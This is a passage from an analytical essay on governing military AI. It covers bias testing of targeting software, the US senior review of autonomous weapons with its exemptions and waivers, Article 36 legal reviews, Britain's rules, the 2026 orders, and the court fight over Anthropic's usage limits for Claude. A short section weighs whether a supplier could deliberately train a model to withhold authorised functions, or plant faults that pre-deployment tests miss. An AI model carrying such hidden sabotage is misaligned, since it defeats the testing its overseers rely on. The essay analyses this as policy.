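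None of this specifies what false-positive rate is acceptable or which groups engineers should test. SIPRI wants states to spell out what the law requires on bias, including how to test for it and how users should allow for it when they verify a target.

### Whether human prejudice is worse

Supporters of these systems can reply that people are prejudiced too, and that their prejudice is harder to audit. Treating young men as fighters was a human habit. Human drivers show racial and gender bias in deciding when to yield to pedestrians, according to *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). Engineers can test software on the same street scene 10,000 times overnight, changing only the colour of a man's skin. A soldier given the same test would notice its purpose and might answer differently on patrol.

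This is a good argument for auditing software, but it supports deployment only if someone audits the software and acts on the result. Software also learns from human records, and the title of the driving study indicates that language models can inherit the drivers' bias. A biased model affects every unit that uses it, and automation bias may keep reviewers from correcting it.

Blanchard and Bruun think AI makes bias harder to scrutinise, because many people contribute to the data, the products are proprietary and decisions come faster. They and the supporters are describing different situations. An outside team with full access to a model can examine it far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a platoon, but a bereaved family or a court without that access may learn less from the model than from questioning a soldier.

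Drinkall proposed that future work test people and software on the same cases. Such a test would need to report errors separately for each group. If analysts wrongly flagged 12 per cent of hill-town civilians and the software wrongly flagged 8 per cent, the software would be safer for those civilians despite its bias.

### What evidence would settle the question

An army could settle much of this for a particular system by publishing a table like the one for the two towns. The table would give both kinds of error for each main group and area, including groups that were rare in the training data, at the threshold the army uses in operations. People outside the development team would establish who was a fighter, using evidence the software had not seen, and human analysts would judge the same cases for comparison. The army would repeat the test with each new version and after several months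 in the field.

Error rates for small groups might need to stay approximate, because an enemy could exploit a precise list of the people the software tends to miss.

If the error rate for the worst-served group stayed within a limit set in advance, and the gaps between groups stayed small after the enemy changed its behaviour, that would be strong evidence that developers can control bias well enough for that use. Testing before deployment would not be enough if large gaps kept returning after updates or appeared whenever the system moved to a new province. For software that picks out fighters without uniforms, the army would first have to show that its labels of who is a fighter are correct, which better algorithms cannot do.

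## Whether reviews before deployment hold in wartime

Test results and bias audits protect people only if someone with the authority to refuse a weapon reads them before it is deployed. The United States has published an unusually detailed procedure for this. War puts pressure on the procedure because soldiers fight without a useful weapon while that weapon is being reviewed.

### How the American senior review works

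The Department of Defense's directive requires three top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Sending a prototype into combat counts as fielding, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental.

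| What the officials must verify | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Interfaces, training and doctrine have demonstrably allowed them to |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the system in those conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
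| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Auditability and unintended bias | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI "will be consistent" with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

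The standard of proof before fielding is lower for bias than for human judgment. The officials need a demonstration that operators can exercise judgment, but on bias they need only conclude that future use will follow the principle of taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". A separate principle requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its data sources and design procedures.

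The directive does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and drones, but it leaves the three officials free to decide what level is appropriate.

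A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the officials who approve autonomous weapons. Neither the department's general counsel nor its director of testing signs the approval, so the officials could approve a weapon over a tester's objection.

Four kinds of system do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
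- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

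In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review afterwards. Under a waiver, the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, but three people no longer have to look at the results and agree.

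### A base's gun and a loitering munition

Suppose an air base wants a radar-directed gun that fires by itself at incoming drones while an operator watches and can stop it. The gun defends a staffed installation, attacks only objects and must react within seconds, so it is exempt from needing any under secretary's approval. Procurement officials record the reason for the exemption, testers try the gun against drones, and lawyers review it before the base receives it.

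The gun would lose its exemption if the base left it running overnight with nobody watching, or set it to fire at people climbing the fence. Moving it to an unstaffed ammunition depot would probably have the same effect. The directive forbids commanders from using a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but relies on them to notice when they do.

This exemption is reasonable because navies have used such guns for decades and few civilian objects look like an attacking missile. But it depends on a weapon's purpose, not its record of errors, so the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably qualify too. They defended troops against missiles under an operator's supervision.

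The loitering munition that searches 90 square kilometres of farmland for "military vehicles" is not exempt from review, because nobody has selected a particular formation for it to attack and it isn't defending anything. The service that wants it must apply to the under secretary for policy before development. Officials would check that a commander can set the area and time, that the munition stops searching if it cannot stay within those limits, and that the designers have planned realistic tests.

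After the trials, the service applies again. The officials now have the trial report, which gives an error rate of one in 1,000, and could work out that a search of this size has about a 30 per cent chance of ending in an attack on a civilian vehicle. They could refuse the munition, or approve it only for searches of six square kilometres. They could also approve it as it is, because the directive requires them to consider the risk to non-targets but sets no maximum for that risk.

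An approved munition needs a new review if its software, its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. A move from farmland to a suburb should meet that test, but a monthly software update might not.

### What is known about the review's record

The Pentagon introduced the senior review in 2012. By 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through it, and little has become public since. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. That November a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023).

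In July 2026 Just Security found no report that the United States had authorised an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not. Projects such as Project Whiplash, which aims to produce armed, autonomous jet skis, may require a decision on whether to authorise one.

Congress may know more, because the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year requires annual reports to it through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

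Supporters of the review can argue that it works by deterrence, and that the absence of known approvals is a sign of success. On this view, a programme manager who expects questions from two under secretaries and a four-star officer will drop a weak proposal, or redesign it so that an operator chooses each target.

Critics can reply that the exemptions and secrecy have made the review meaningless. A manufacturer can exempt an autonomous drone from review by removing the mode that lets it attack without approval, even if operators then approve every target within two seconds. Outsiders would not find out if officials approved a dangerous weapon or waived its review.

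The silence fits both accounts, but it could also be because the American services, until recently, did not want many weapons that needed the review. The two sides could also disagree about a redesign that adds an approval button, which is a success if operators use it to exercise judgment and an evasion if they press it automatically. The best evidence would be the written exemption decisions and records of how often operators reject a target.

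### Legal reviews under Article 36

Most countries have no equivalent of the senior review, but many have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

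Each state decides who carries out the review. In Britain, military lawyers do it at the defence ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its conclusions, and Britain does not publish individual reviews.

A reviewer asks whether a weapon is banned outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether anyone can aim it at a lawful target, judging each by the weapon's normal or expected use. A loitering munition, for example, would pass because an army could use it lawfully against an armoured column in an empty desert. Whether a captain may launch it over a farming district is mostly a separate question, which the law leaves to the people planning the attack. Reviewers can limit such uses by attaching conditions, such as a ban on use near towns, but these protect civilians only if the captain is told about them.

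A lawyer can review a new type of bullet once, because every later bullet is the same. But when a weapon uses recognition software that learns, the review covers only the version that the engineers tested, and states have not agreed on when an update requires a new review.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's defence ministry also published internal rules for "dependable" AI in November 2024. They apply to military AI generally, so they cover the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Projects need an assessment of their ethical risks, including bias, and the ministry's leaders decide on the riskiest ones.

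The ministry's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this may mean setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand, so the six-square-kilometre version of the loitering munition would not necessarily be excluded.

| | American senior review | Article 36 review | British dependable-AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
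| Who reviews | Three top defence officials | Whoever the state appoints; in Britain, military lawyers | Responsible senior officers, with the riskiest projects going higher |
| What it covers | Autonomous weapons outside four exemptions | All new weapons | Military AI, including software that is not a weapon |
| What the public sees | The rules | The treaty text, and some states' procedures | The rules |
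| Grounds for refusal | Failure to meet the directive's requirements | Conflict with international law | Unacceptable risk or too little human involvement |

The British rules cover the most systems, and the American rules state most precisely who must sign. Only Article 36 is a treaty obligation. Britain and the United States can each rewrite their own rules. The public cannot check individual decisions under any of the three.

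### The orders of 2026

In 2026 the American government tried to field military AI faster. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts for AI services. The strategy's section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

President Trump followed in June with an order to accelerate the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticised earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy" and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees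 within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of an update before the public does.

The order retains testing. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. It also calls for a test range for national security AI if Congress funds it. Commanders remain accountable at every level. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the order places accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

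The order is narrower than the directive on bias. It prohibits only "ideological bias" in AI and does not mention errors that affect some groups of civilians more than others. The updated directive must be consistent with the order. Officials could keep the existing principle on unintended bias without contradicting the order, but the order does not require them to.

In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The new manager is not one of the directive's signatories, so the post did not in itself change the senior review. But it could affect how many weapons reach the review and how hard someone senior pushes for their approval.

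Guidance issued in the autumn on weapons that shoot down drones bears more directly on approvals. On 10 November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described it as an attempt to reform the department's lengthy procedures for buying and fielding such weapons. Many of these weapons, like the air base's gun, are already exempt from senior review, so any time saved must come from the ordinary approvals, testing or legal review that they still have to go through.

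The largest change is the Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that its purpose is to address a buying system that has not kept pace with technology. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these dates:

- 4 December 2026 for guidance to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics;
- 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment;
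- 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander;
- 1 October 2027 for starting operations.

None of the milestones concerns testing or weapons reviews. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the needed legislation.

Hegseth wants the command to have powers like those of an armed service. It might then choose weapons, write the doctrine for them and help to use them, much as Special Operations Command does. The 2023 directive makes the head of Special Operations Command responsible for tests, legal reviews and applications for senior review. It does not give the new command these duties because the command did not exist when the directive was written. The general rules for combatant commands would limit how the new command uses weapons, but an updated directive should make it explicitly responsible for reviews of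 the weapons it buys.

The senior review is still required, but these measures give more people a reason to finish it quickly or avoid it. The office that checks the tests also has about half the civilian staff it had in early 2025.

### Where the delay comes from

Three officials can read and sign a file in a week, but gathering the evidence for it may take years. In the earlier example of 1,000 launches, the limit was one error in 6,000. Supporting that rate takes about 18,000 error-free trials, which would take three years at a test range that runs 500 a month.

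An army at war can complete trials faster. The unit in the earlier example of staged release, which flies 50 unarmed missions a day, would reach 18,000 trials in 60 days. Such trials have weaknesses, but a wartime government might accept a two-month delay. Officials who want speed could therefore pay for more drones, analysts and testers instead of shortening the list of things to prove.

The waiver is harder to defend in its present form because, without a time limit, an emergency exception can become permanent for that weapon. A real emergency may justify fielding a weapon before the officials have met, for example if an enemy starts to jam every piloted drone on a front. But the waiver could expire after 60 days unless the officials approved the weapon on the evidence collected by then.

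### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to set its own condition on the use of its language model, Claude. The documents appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

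That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In a January email, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

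At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until the 27th to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

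The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation, insisted on "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" (the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, or DoW). He also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and might disable or alter its model during a war. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

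If that account is right, the Pentagon had a legitimate worry, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to answer the telephone. But that worry is about the procedure for exceptions, and would not show that Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Michael, who argued against the supplier's limit, is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

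### What the courts decided

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon used two procurement laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. The California court provisionally blocked one designation in March. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The judge also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law used for that designation.

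The judge rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and the government did not explain in its evidence why these tests would miss hidden faults. But the judge also confirmed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

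The appeals court in Washington, which considered the other law, reached a different result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

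The two findings can be reconciled. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon already runs, but it could train the next one differently. The Pentagon would rely on its own testing to catch such a change. If it doubts that its tests would detect a deliberate change, it should also worry about accidental ones, although a skilled saboteur's changes would be harder to find.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings that had favoured the executive.

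### Who should set the conditions

The cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier that thinks a language model is not reliable enough to select targets, and neither court had to decide whether the supplier was right.

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A company could also forbid a defensive system that would have saved a ship's crew, or change its terms halfway through a war.

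Anthropic's best argument is that it has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may not discover for months. "Lawful" is also a weak standard for reliability, because the law of war does not specify an acceptable error rate. A weapon that used Claude to select targets would normally need senior review, which could supply a stricter standard. But the review is only department policy, so a contract that permits every lawful use leaves the company relying on a procedure that the Pentagon can rewrite, waive and keep secret.

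A single company's refusal has limited effect. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a less reliable model, the refusal could make the resulting weapon more dangerous. The June order makes refusing riskier for companies, because it tells agencies to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to prevent the government from using an AI system its personnel depend on.

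The supplier's role can be separated from that of the officials who approve a weapon. The supplier could have a duty to tell reviewers which tasks its model fails at, how often, and which tests it has never run. Officials would have to answer those warnings in writing before approving the weapon. The supplier could still decline to sell, but it would have no veto during operations. Congress has so far mostly asked for reports, but it could write the review into law and limit how long waivers last, so that a defense secretary could not drop the review by memo. Elected legislators would then set the conditions.

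### What disclosure would show whether reviews work

The Pentagon could publish several figures each year without helping an enemy:

- how many autonomous weapons the services submitted for review, and how many the officials approved, refused or returned for changes;
- how many weapons received each exemption;
- how many waivers the deputy secretary granted, and how long each lasted;
- how many approved weapons changed their software or surroundings, and how many of those went through a new review.

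Suppose that, of 60 proposals over five years, 40 were exempt, the services withdrew or redesigned 12, and officials approved five and refused three. The 15 withdrawn, redesigned or refused would support the claim that the review deters weak proposals. If instead 58 were exempt and two had waivers, the figures would favor the critics.

An independent auditor with security clearance, such as Congress's audit agency, could examine a random sample of the files to check whether exemptions were claimed honestly, which totals alone would not show. For semi-autonomous weapons, the auditor would compare how long operators looked at each target with how often they rejected one, preferably in exercises where testers had planted wrong targets. An operator who approved nearly all the wrong targets within seconds would not really be supervising the weapon.

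The auditor should also track approved weapons after they enter service. If the officials accepted an error rate of one in 1,000 and the rate in confirmed strikes appeared to be one in 100, either the tests were poor or commanders were using the weapon outside its approved conditions. Britain could publish similar totals for its legal reviews and AI risk assessments, and the Geneva expert group could propose a common format when it meets in 2027.

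Wartime figures would best show whether reviews hold. A sharp rise in approvals during a war, with fewer trials behind each one, would suggest that officials were relaxing the review under pressure. The review would be holding if officials kept refusing weapons and let waivers lapse when the evidence did not arrive.
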